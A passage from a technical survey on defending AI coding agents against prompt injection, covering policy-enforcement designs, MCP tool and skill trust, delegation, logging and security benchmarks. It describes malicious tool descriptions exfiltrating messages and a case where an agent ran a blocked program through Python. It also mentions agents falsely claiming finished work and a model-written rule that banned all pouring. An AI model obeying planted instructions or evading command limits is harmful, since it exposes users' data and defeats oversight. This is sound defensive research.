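SEAgent's attack success rate of zero is harder to interpret without a completion rate on the same tasks. Its rule against sensitive changes after reading external content resembles one that Costa and colleagues tested, which cut an ordinary agent's completion rate in banking from 99% to 38%. SEAgent's rule may similarly reduce the number of tasks it completes. On API-Bank, a different benchmark, SEAgent made 68% of tool calls correctly with its memory system on, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent.

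GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist far more of these attacks without help. But an attacker can still weaken a model's resistance by rewording the instruction. Rewording doesn't work against a rule that refuses every upload, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

### What the guarantees cover

Each design guarantees something fairly narrow, and only if certain parts are correct:

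| Design | Guarantee | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The set of allowed calls never grows without approval | The first policy and each approval |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the planned steps | The plan and the separation of the models |
| FIDES | Data cannot flow directly to a place the policy forbids | The labels and the policy |
| SEAgent | No tool call completes a forbidden path | The labels and the rules |
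| PORTICO | The agent cannot use an expired right | The contract, the list of what each tool does, and the events that end grants |

All of them assume that every action goes through the checker and that an attacker cannot alter it. This isn't always true of existing agents. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that their file access checks ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input.

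Progent and FIDES also assume an honest user. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it offers no guarantee against a malicious tool with a false description. SEAgent allows for malicious users and untrusted third-party agents, but it assumes the tools come from a trusted supplier.

Costa and colleagues define the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, called explicit secrecy, precisely. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

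*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> implies *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

where =<sub>L</sub> means that the public parts are identical. Someone who sees only the public results of that sequence therefore learns nothing about the secrets. But the choice of sequence may itself depend on a secret. If an agent emails a colleague only when a confidential figure is high, the arrival of the email reveals something even if its text doesn't. Lampson's covert channels leak information in a similarly indirect way. Ruling out such leaks would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

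These guarantees don't cover harm from actions that the rules permit. An agent allowed to edit source code can add a security weakness to it. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who steers an agent towards one product among several valid choices. Progent also doesn't address false statements in the agent's answer to the user.

### Who writes the rules?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which people find hard to write. It adds that a malicious tool result might cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver check addresses the second problem if whoever approves expansions does so carefully, but approval fatigue means that care can't be assumed.

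The evidence on policies written by models is mixed. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, GPT-4o's policies cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written policies stopped those attacks too. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec that caught 87% of risky programs. Some of these rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples, while others were too broad. When Wang and colleagues asked for a rule to stop a household robot from pouring liquids unsafely, o1 banned all pouring, even for watering plants.

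Even so, a model that drafts a policy has two advantages over one that judges each action. It can finish its first draft before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a person can check the draft before work starts. But it cannot include limits that nobody has stated, so the policy may permit too much. Action classifiers approved out-of-scope actions for the same reason in the tests described earlier.

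Labels raise the same problem. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gave them a clear test of the enforcement, but a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels and people correct them. SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank, both after the agent had used Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. This would remove the alarms, but also the protection against instructions planted in an article.

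Santos-Grueiro scored most of his tests against the same contracts that PORTICO enforced. Those tests found no violations, which shows that the enforcement worked, but not that the contracts set the right limits.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Strict rules cause the most trouble when the agent has to read untrusted content to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this category, but only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. Once the planner has read the file, its context is untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The policy is designed to do this because someone could have altered the file, but it leaves the user's task unfinished.

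Debugging also depends heavily on what the agent reads. An error message may determine which file it opens next, so that step can't be planned before the first test run. The planner can have a quarantined model choose from a fixed list of next steps, which works if somebody can list the useful steps in advance. An operator could also mark a document as trusted once an injection detector has cleared it, but Costa and colleagues warn that this weakens the guarantee because the detector can be wrong.

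Some of the lost utility is due to the model rather than the rules. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the more capable o1. Across all tasks, the switch to o1 increased its lead over an ordinary agent with the same policy checks from 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer models will probably recover more of this utility, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

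PORTICO's results show that letting agents request more access can help them complete far more tasks. On a set of coding tasks, agents completed 21% with only their initial access, 87% with temporary grants, and 97% with a fixed allowlist that offered broader access from the start. On real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when grants never expired. In the failed runs, the contract ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, or the model didn't ask again.

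These designs work best with narrow tools, because the purpose of a call to `run_tests` is easy to check automatically, while a shell command can do almost anything. PORTICO works out the effects of the commands it can classify, and refuses the rest or asks for approval. The repair in the example task needs only tools for reading and editing project files and running tests. A developer could therefore write its policy in a few lines and use a sandbox without network access to contain whatever the tests run.

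## How are outside tools, instructions and other agents trusted?

A policy can allow `get_issue` and forbid `delete_issue`, but it relies on each tool doing what its name suggests. Many of an agent's tools, packaged instructions and project settings now come from outside companies or strangers. Developers have to decide how far to trust each one, often without having read it.

### How an agent gets a tool through MCP

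Suppose the developer in the example task wants the agent to read the bug report behind the failing test. The report is in an online issue tracker whose owner runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools in a standard format. The client is the part of the harness that communicates with this server.

The current version of the MCP specification came out on July 28, 2026. One of its chapters, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out how an agent finds and uses a tool:

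1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the arguments it accepts. The harness normally puts this text into the model's context.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, which the harness adds to the context.

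For the issue tracker, an entry in the list and a later call might look like this in shortened form:

```json
{"name": "get_issue",
 "description": "Return the title and text of one issue",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"number": {"type": "integer"}}},
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_issue", "arguments": {"number": 214}}}
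```

In the previous version of the Model Context Protocol, a client had to open a session first. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, to include in later calls. The specification warns that on a server with logins a handle is "a name, not a capability", so the server must check on every call that the caller may use it.

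The `readOnlyHint` in the example is one of four hints about a tool's behaviour. The other three cover whether the tool may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. A client might skip an approval prompt for a tool marked read-only, but a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files this way. Clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. In a March post about these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox instead.

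### Logging in to an MCP server

The issue tracker also needs to know whose issues it may show. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets permission through OAuth, a widely used web standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses, points to an authorisation server, and can name the rights that the request needs.
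2. The client opens the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for this one MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and names it as the recipient.

Tying the token to one server limits the damage if that server is malicious. For example, the owner of a malicious issue tracker can't use the token to read the company's cloud storage if the storage service checks which server the token is for.

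A client should start with few rights. If the agent later wants to comment on an issue and its token covers only reading, the server names the missing right and the client requests a new token. The specification has the client ask for

S<sub>new</sub> = S<sub>old</sub> ∪ S<sub>needed</sub>

so that the agent keeps the rights it already had. Over a long session, rights therefore tend to accumulate, which is the problem that PORTICO addresses by cancelling them.

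Authorisation is optional in MCP. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations have no authentication. It also objected that MCP leaves token expiry and revocation to developers. The July revision of MCP tightened the login steps, for example by making clients check which authorisation server sent a reply, but kept authorisation optional.

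A login doesn't help much if the user grants too much access. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their projects, so a compromised tool could copy private material into a public project. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, describes a narrower GitHub set-up for automated workflows. In this set-up, the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions handles all writing, and an allowlist determines which tools the agent can see.

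### Harmful code and harmful text

Anthropic points out that any outside resource's code may do harm when it runs, and its text may redirect the model. Reading the source code, verifying the publisher's signature and pinning the version address only the first risk, so a legitimate issue tracker can still return a bug report that contains a planted instruction.

| Added resource | Risk from its code | Risk from its text |
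|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | It runs on the user's computer, often outside the sandbox | Its descriptions and results enter the context |
| Remote MCP server | It runs elsewhere, but receives whatever the agent sends | Its descriptions and results enter the context |
| Skill (a packaged procedure) | Its scripts run with the agent's access | Its instructions direct the agent's work |
| Project settings | They can make the harness run commands | They can add standing instructions to every session |
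| Another agent's report | Only code that someone later runs | It may repeat a planted instruction |

A tool's description can redirect an agent before the agent calls the tool. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. The boundary between the two servers failed because text from one could influence how the agent used the other.

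The risk therefore depends on the combination of tools an agent has. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the example task, the issue tracker supplies untrusted text and the project folder may contain private data. Adding a tool for posting comments would give the agent a way to send that data out, even though each tool might pass a review on its own.

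Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that stops an agent from publishing anything through the server, but the Model Context Protocol project reports that only about 17% of users turn it on.

### Tools that change after approval

A developer can read a local tool's code and pin its version, so that the program that runs is the one they reviewed. But the owner of a remote server can change how it behaves at any time. Anthropic therefore warns that a user's decision to trust a remote tool may later become invalid. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server had a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

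The specification allows a server to change its list of tools and to notify clients when it does. The NSA found that users often get no notice and no new request for consent. A client could store a fingerprint of each description the user approved and ask again if the description changes. This would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp case, but it would not catch a server that changes what a tool does while keeping the same description, because that code runs on someone else's computer.

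Pinning has drawbacks too. A pinned tool gets no security fixes until someone reviews a new version, and it may still fetch new data from the internet because pinning freezes only its code. A flaw in a local tool can do more direct damage because the tool runs on the developer's own machine. The NSA still prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak. Anthropic suggests using fake data in a contained environment to try out remote servers that aren't in its reviewed directory.

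Even a tool's name can mislead, because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to get their own code loaded. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients add a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, because another server may use the same name.

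### Skills

A skill packages instructions, often with scripts, for a recurring kind of job, such as releasing a new version of a program. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

where C determines whether the skill suits the situation, π is the procedure (in words, code or both), T determines when it has finished, and R is the name and arguments through which an agent calls it. A tool performs one operation and returns. A skill can direct dozens of tool calls, so its author influences everything the agent does until T ends it.

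Skills are hard to screen because they consist of instructions, so a harmful step can look like an ordinary part of the procedure. By contrast, an instruction to the agent in a bug report is suspicious because it does not belong there.

Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole service keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. The chance that a given skill is malicious also depends on how many skills the marketplace held, but the campaign shows that a marketplace listing is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

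Jiang and colleagues discuss a remedy called trust tiers, which tie a skill's access to how far the operator trusts it. An operator might let an in-house skill run commands freely, keep a known company's skill in a sandbox without network access, and allow skills from unknown authors to contain only written instructions. The last tier isn't safe by itself, because the agent can carry out the instructions with its own tools. The limits therefore have to apply both to the skill's scripts and to the agent while it follows the skill.

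Agents can also write their own skills, which removes the need to trust an outside author, but these skills can still contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while self-generated skills lowered it by 1.3 points.

### Project trust

A repository can contain agent settings as well as code. Some of these settings define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. A developer who downloads a stranger's project to review a proposed change has not agreed to run anything in it.

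In the most direct of the three Claude Code flaws described earlier, a hook could run before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. The harness started the hook without calling the model, so neither training the model nor adding an action classifier would have stopped it.

Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. This advice probably applies widely, since Plaskett examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and found that flaws in one agent often appeared in another because their designers had made similar choices.

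Even when the trust question appears at the right moment, few developers are likely to read every settings file before they accept a project, and the project's next update may add new ones. It is safer to prevent projects from controlling the most dangerous settings, as Claude Code does with bypass mode and the credential swap.

### Does an agent act as its user or as itself?

If the agent comments on the bug report, the issue tracker has to record someone as the author. The simplest choice is to let the agent use the developer's account, so that it can never do more than the developer could. But the agent then has access to everything the developer has, the logs don't show which of them acted, and revoking the agent's access may also lock out the developer.

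The alternative is to make the agent a principal, a party with its own identity and rights, which an administrator can limit and revoke separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted register, and systems to refuse any unregistered agent.

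An agent with its own rights can become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they couldn't do themselves. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own rights allow this, and nothing checks whether the user's rights do.

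Anthropic suggests the answer may be a blend of the two. Cowork's session tokens already work somewhat like this, since the agent acts for the user but with fewer rights. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a client act either for a user or on its own behalf.

### Recording and narrowing delegation

One way to combine the two positions is to allow an action only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

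R<sub>effective</sub> = R<sub>user</sub> ∩ R<sub>agent</sub> ∩ R<sub>task</sub>

In the patch scenario, the user had no right to delete firewall logs, so the agent would have had to refuse. When an agent passes work to a subagent, the subagent's rights should be a subset of the agent's own. For the example task, the record of these grants might be:

| From | To | Rights | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
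| Developer | Coding agent | Read issue 214, edit the project, run tests, push to one branch | When the session closes |
| Coding agent | Subagent | Read the project, run tests | When the subagent reports back |

Even if the subagent reads the planted instruction, it has no permission to push anything, and its access ends when it reports back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for recording chains of permission grants like this one, setting an expiry time for each delegation, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges.

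They also want systems to check identity and permission on every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent relies on a permission decision cached at start-up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions without the new check they should have needed.

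Narrow delegation doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. Proof of identity doesn't prevent such misuse either. The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, but a hijacked agent would pass this check because prompt injection changes the agent's context, not its code.

### What the logs have to show

Anthropic's finding that an injected agent's log shows only a successful, authorised request means that a list of actions isn't enough. An investigator also needs to know who delegated the action and what the agent had read beforehand. A more useful entry for the comment on the bug report might look like this:

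```
14:02  user: dev-17   agent: coder-3   grant: 1
call:    post_comment(issue=214, text="Fixed in the cart module")
result:  accepted, fingerprint 9f2c...
sources: issue 214 (outside author), tests/cart.py
```

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends logging the information an agent retrieved and any change in its privileges. A call may pass through several companies' systems, so the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises tracking labels. These let an operator follow one request from the user's application through the MCP server to the services behind it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

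An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake or an attack. The six agencies therefore recommend running agents in environments without write access to logs and requiring human approval for any request to delete logs. They acknowledge that comprehensive logs are hard to use because long chains of reasoning and large contexts fill them with repetitive material.

### NIST's project and the six-agency guidance

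The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is studying how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, how to prevent anyone from later denying an action, and how to limit prompt injection.

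The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST also began a series of articles on the subject with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project is still soliciting comments, so companies that deploy agents today have to make their own arrangements.

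The six agencies offer more definite advice. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact.

Some companies already go well beyond this. Anthropic writes that its agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It argues that not using agents means giving up more as they become more capable. The agencies were writing for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, for whom a failure may do far more harm. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies present measurements showing how much access is too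 much.

The agencies also suggest that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work didn't reliably make teams safer. Human approval of high-stakes actions is easier to defend, as long as there are few enough requests for people to read them properly.

### Trust between agents and in saved memory

A subagent can protect the main agent from untrusted text by reading a web page itself and returning only the facts. But Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than an ordinary tool result. If an instruction planted in the page makes it into the report, the main agent then trusts it more than if it had read the page directly.

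The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem among larger agents. In their scenario, other agents come to rely on a procurement agent without checking its work. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity.

The NSA advises treating each output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component that has passed a review. FIDES's labels would have the same effect, since a report based on an untrusted page would stay untrusted. Restricting what a subagent may return, as FIDES does with its quarantined model, also makes it harder for a planted instruction to be passed on.

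A prompt injection can persist in saved material and load again each time the agent starts. Anthropic says this can happen in product memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the working files of long-running agents. It expects that classifiers will increasingly have to screen this material at the start of a session.

Such a classifier's task would be easier if the harness recorded the origin of each note. In the earlier example, the harness would mark the progress file's line about uploading the configuration as written after the agent had read a stranger's file. But in a project that accepts outside contributions, nearly every note might have this mark, because most of the agent's work is reading the repository.

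A harness could instead separate standing instructions, which only a person can change, from the agent's working notes, which the agent reads as information in later sessions. The planted line might still mislead the agent in its next session, but it would no longer look like an instruction from the developer.

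## How well do these protections work when measured?

The results so far come from tests with different tasks, attackers and models, and AI companies ran or paid for many of these tests. To find out how much a protection helps and what drawbacks it has for the user, a tester has to run the same test with and without it.

### What a sound test needs

Testing whether a network rule protects the developer in the example task requires a legitimate task, here the repair, and an attack, here the planted instruction. Without the legitimate task, an agent that refused every request would pass, because it would never leak the credentials. After each run, one program checks whether the repair works, and another checks whether the credentials reached the outside address. The results are reported separately because a single score could not distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that made the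 repair and leaked the credentials.

The tester then repeats the runs without the network rule and compares the rates:

change in attack success = rate<sub>on</sub> − rate<sub>off</sub>

with the same subtraction for utility. A low attack success rate with the rule on proves little by itself, because the model might have resisted the attack anyway. That was the problem with Trajectory Labs' zero for Claude Code's auto mode. The AgentDojo comparisons described earlier avoid it, but they tested research designs, while most developers use commercial products.

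### ToolEmu and the limits of a model as judge

Building working tools for every test takes a lot of effort, so ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, had a language model imitate them by writing a plausible result for each tool call. Another model then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had behaved safely. Researchers could try out dangerous situations with little effort, but the second model had only the text record to judge from, since no real file or account had changed.

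*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) cites research on two ways that judging an agent by its text can go wrong. The agent may refuse a request in words while its tool call carries the request out. It may also claim to have finished a job that it hasn't, and a model acting as judge may not notice. The benchmark itself uses fixed programs to inspect files, databases and the servers that would receive stolen data.

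In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to write a scheduler that retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance notes falsely describe emptying a job queue as a necessary step. Nine checks cover the requested work, and five cover harmful effects such as emptying the queue, sending out a build token or deleting recovery snapshots. The agent can complete the task without causing any of these harmful effects.

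### Protections in 40 coding harnesses

Before running any tests, Zhu and colleagues examined which protections coding products have. They studied 27 open-source and 13 closed-source harnesses as of August 2026, and sorted their security settings into ten mechanisms:

- automatic approval, which removes a protection
- network isolation
- command allowlists
- command denylists, which forbid particular commands
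- MCP permissions
- prompt injection filters
- path restrictions
- read-only mode
- audit logs
- project trust

Two researchers and three language models independently rated whether each mechanism was present in each harness. Of the 400 combinations of mechanism and harness, they confirmed 205 as present and 83 as absent, and could not settle the other 112. Most of the unsettled combinations involved closed-source products, for which the raters could not settle 53%, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

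Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were off by default. That figure overstates the problem because it includes 26 cases of automatic approval, which is safer off, and 30 read-only modes, which would stop a coding agent from doing its main job. Leaving out both mechanisms, 53 of 144 (37%) were off by default, which is still a lot of protection that users have to know about and find.

### The 2,500 trials

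Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms, leaving out audit logs because they don't prevent anything. They wrote or adapted 23 tasks and ran them in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison. They ran ten trials for each combination of task, harness and setting, and started every trial in a fresh container.

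Their rates count checks rather than trials. Utility is the share of checks on the requested work that passed, and attack success is the share of possible harmful effects that occurred. The table gives the results for eight protections, using only harnesses that could run with the protection both on and off:

| Protection | Harnesses | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
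| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

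The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each protection was tested on its own two to four tasks and against its own attacks. A denylist that leaves 1.3% of one set of harmful effects is not necessarily stronger than an allowlist that leaves 50% of another.

Some averages also hide large differences between products. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme. But attack success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code. A likely reason is that the products enforce the rule in different places. In Codex's sandbox, the operating system blocks writes outside the project, while a rule that covers only the harness's own tools can miss a script that writes files itself.

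All the utility lost under project trust came from Gemini CLI, which would not start in a folder marked as untrusted. The other four harnesses lost no utility, and the success rate of attacks on them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

The injection filter in gptme looks for explicit signs of an injected instruction and adds a warning. It reduced harmful effects only slightly, from 16 to 14 out of 60. Many of the attacks were worded as routine steps in the project's workflow, so they contained few of the signs the filter looks for.

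### What automatic approval changed

The ninth mechanism was automatic approval, which skips the harness's permission checks. This is closer to Claude Code's bypass mode than to its auto mode. When automatic approval was off, a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests in place of a person.

| Harness | Attack success, reviewed → automatic | Utility, reviewed → automatic |
|---|---|---|
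| Codex | 81.7% → 96.7% | 95.4% → 96.2% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% → 100% | 94.6% → 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% → 100% | 94.6% → 96.9% |
| gptme | 45.0% → 100% | 66.9% → 97.7% |
| Qwen Code | 0% → 90.0% | 50.0% → 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% → 86.7% | 60.8% → 93.1% |
| All six | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

Automatic approval made every harness less safe, but how much it helped the user varied widely. In Qwen Code, review stopped every attack and nearly half of the legitimate work. In Gemini CLI, it stopped almost every attack and lowered utility by about two points. The reviewing model and its criteria were the same throughout, so the difference probably comes from which actions each harness submits for review and how it continues after a refusal.

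Codex gained least from review, probably because its `on-request` policy skips review for actions that the sandbox permits. The exact percentages depend heavily on one task, the job scheduler, which supplied 50 of the 60 attack checks for each harness.

### Why two strong protections cost so much utility

Network isolation stopped nearly every harmful effect but reduced utility by 24.5 percentage points. With isolation on, 162 fewer utility checks passed. Of those, 161 covered necessary network use, while checks on local code hardly changed.

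In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of dependencies and install them from a package registry. The installation also triggered a hidden program that sent data to an attacker's server. Isolation in Claude Code blocked both the attacker's server and the registry, which cut attack success on this task from 100% to zero and utility from 96% to 76%.

An allowlist containing only the registry would probably have let the installation finish while still blocking the attacker's server. Installing the packages before the agent started, as Codex's cloud version does, would probably have worked too, provided the hidden program found nothing worth stealing during installation. The 24.5-point loss therefore comes from cutting off the network in tasks that need it, and a more carefully configured rule should reduce it.

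Read-only mode lowered utility by 34 points for a similar reason. Of the 367 utility checks lost, 347 required the agent to save changes. Its security benefit is also harder to measure, because few attacks succeeded without it. Harmful effects fell from 10 to 1 out of 120. Read-only mode makes sense for a code review or an investigation, where the agent has nothing to save.

### Why blocking a command may not block its effect

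A command list controls which commands an agent may run, but many commands can have the same effect. For example, an agent can delete a file with a delete command or by running a program that deletes files as part of a larger task. If the list restricts only the delete command, the agent can still delete the file by running the program.

Zhu and colleagues observed this with an allowlist in Qwen Code. A project's documentation falsely claimed that the agent had to run a certain checking program. The harness refused to run the program because it was not on the allowlist, but the list allowed Python, and the agent used Python to run it. All the requested work passed its checks, and all three harmful effects occurred. In another trial with the same allowlist, the agent completed the task without running the program.

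Allowlists reduced attack success from 100% to 23.3% in Claude Code, but only from 100% to 95% in gptme and from 95% to 80% in Codex. An allowlist permits anything its broadest entry can do, and a coding agent can rarely do without an interpreter such as Python, which can run arbitrary code. The broad allow rules that many Claude Code and Codex users write have the same weakness.

Denylists did much better in these tests, but they can only block commands that someone thought to list. With gptme's built-in denylist, which users cannot switch off, 40% of attacks still succeeded, about the same as in other harnesses with no denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation suggests that it is more reliable to put the check on the protected file or server itself, as an operating system does with a read-only folder.

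Part of the gain in utility from denylists came from blocking attacks. In 15 of the 29 additional checks that passed, the denylist had prevented an attack from putting a secret key into the agent's report, which would have made the report invalid. A user whose project contains no attack would not see that part of the gain.

### How repeated attempts change a score

An attacker who controls a web page or a public project can often try many times. Testers therefore report both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of a fixed number of attempts does.

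The Agent Red Teaming benchmark made this way of scoring widely known. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the month-long public competition behind it, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. An AI judge scored each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7% when counted by session, so the choice of denominator alone can change a result almost fourfold.

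The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt succeeded in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

A year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on a part of this benchmark that covers 19 indirect prompt injection scenarios. The attack success rates given earlier, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100, come from this test. Anthropic calls those attempts adaptive, but according to its May 2026 system card, a document that reports a new model's test results, the attacks came from a pool that had already worked on several models, so nobody revised them in response to what Opus 4.7 did. The success rate after 100 attempts was 6.0% when the model reasoned before answering and 4.8% when it didn't. The newer Opus 4.8 did worse, at 9.6% and 14.4% respectively.

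With 100 independent attempts, the success rate would have been about 9.5%, as calculated earlier. The lower measured figure suggests that the failures were concentrated. Suppose they all came from one of the 19 scenarios. An attempt there would succeed 1.9% of the time, and the average across all scenarios after 100 attempts would be

(1 − (1 − 0.019)<sup>100</sup>) / 19 ≈ 4.5%

which is close to the published scores. In this hypothetical case, an attacker would get nowhere in 18 scenarios and succeed about 85% of the time in the other. An operator whose product resembled that one scenario could take little comfort from the average.

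In July 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming because its models scored too well for the benchmark to separate them. It switched to a newer one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, built with Gray Swan, the company behind the original competition, and several partners. It also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learned from earlier Claude models and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table compares scores for models without added safeguards, except that GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some in its public service:

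| Test | Model | One attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Shade, coding | Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 2.3% | 60% within 200 |
| Shade, coding | Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 0.56% | 32.5% within 200 |

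The two results for Opus 4.7 show how much the attacker matters. The model seemed nearly immune to a fixed pool of attacks, but an attacker trained for the 40 coding scenarios succeeded in 24 of them. Opus 5 did better but still failed in 13. Anthropic points out that Shade has unusual advantages, since real attackers seldom know the exact set-up they are attacking and are easier to detect when they make repeated attempts.

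### Safeguards against a persistent attacker

A safeguard can lower the success rate of a single attack without stopping an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's products use probes, small detectors that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, probes reduced the share of successful attacks from 7.1% to 5.1%. But the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight out of 14, a difference small enough to be chance.

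The probes helped more in coding. For Opus 5, they cut successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and broken scenarios from 13 to four.

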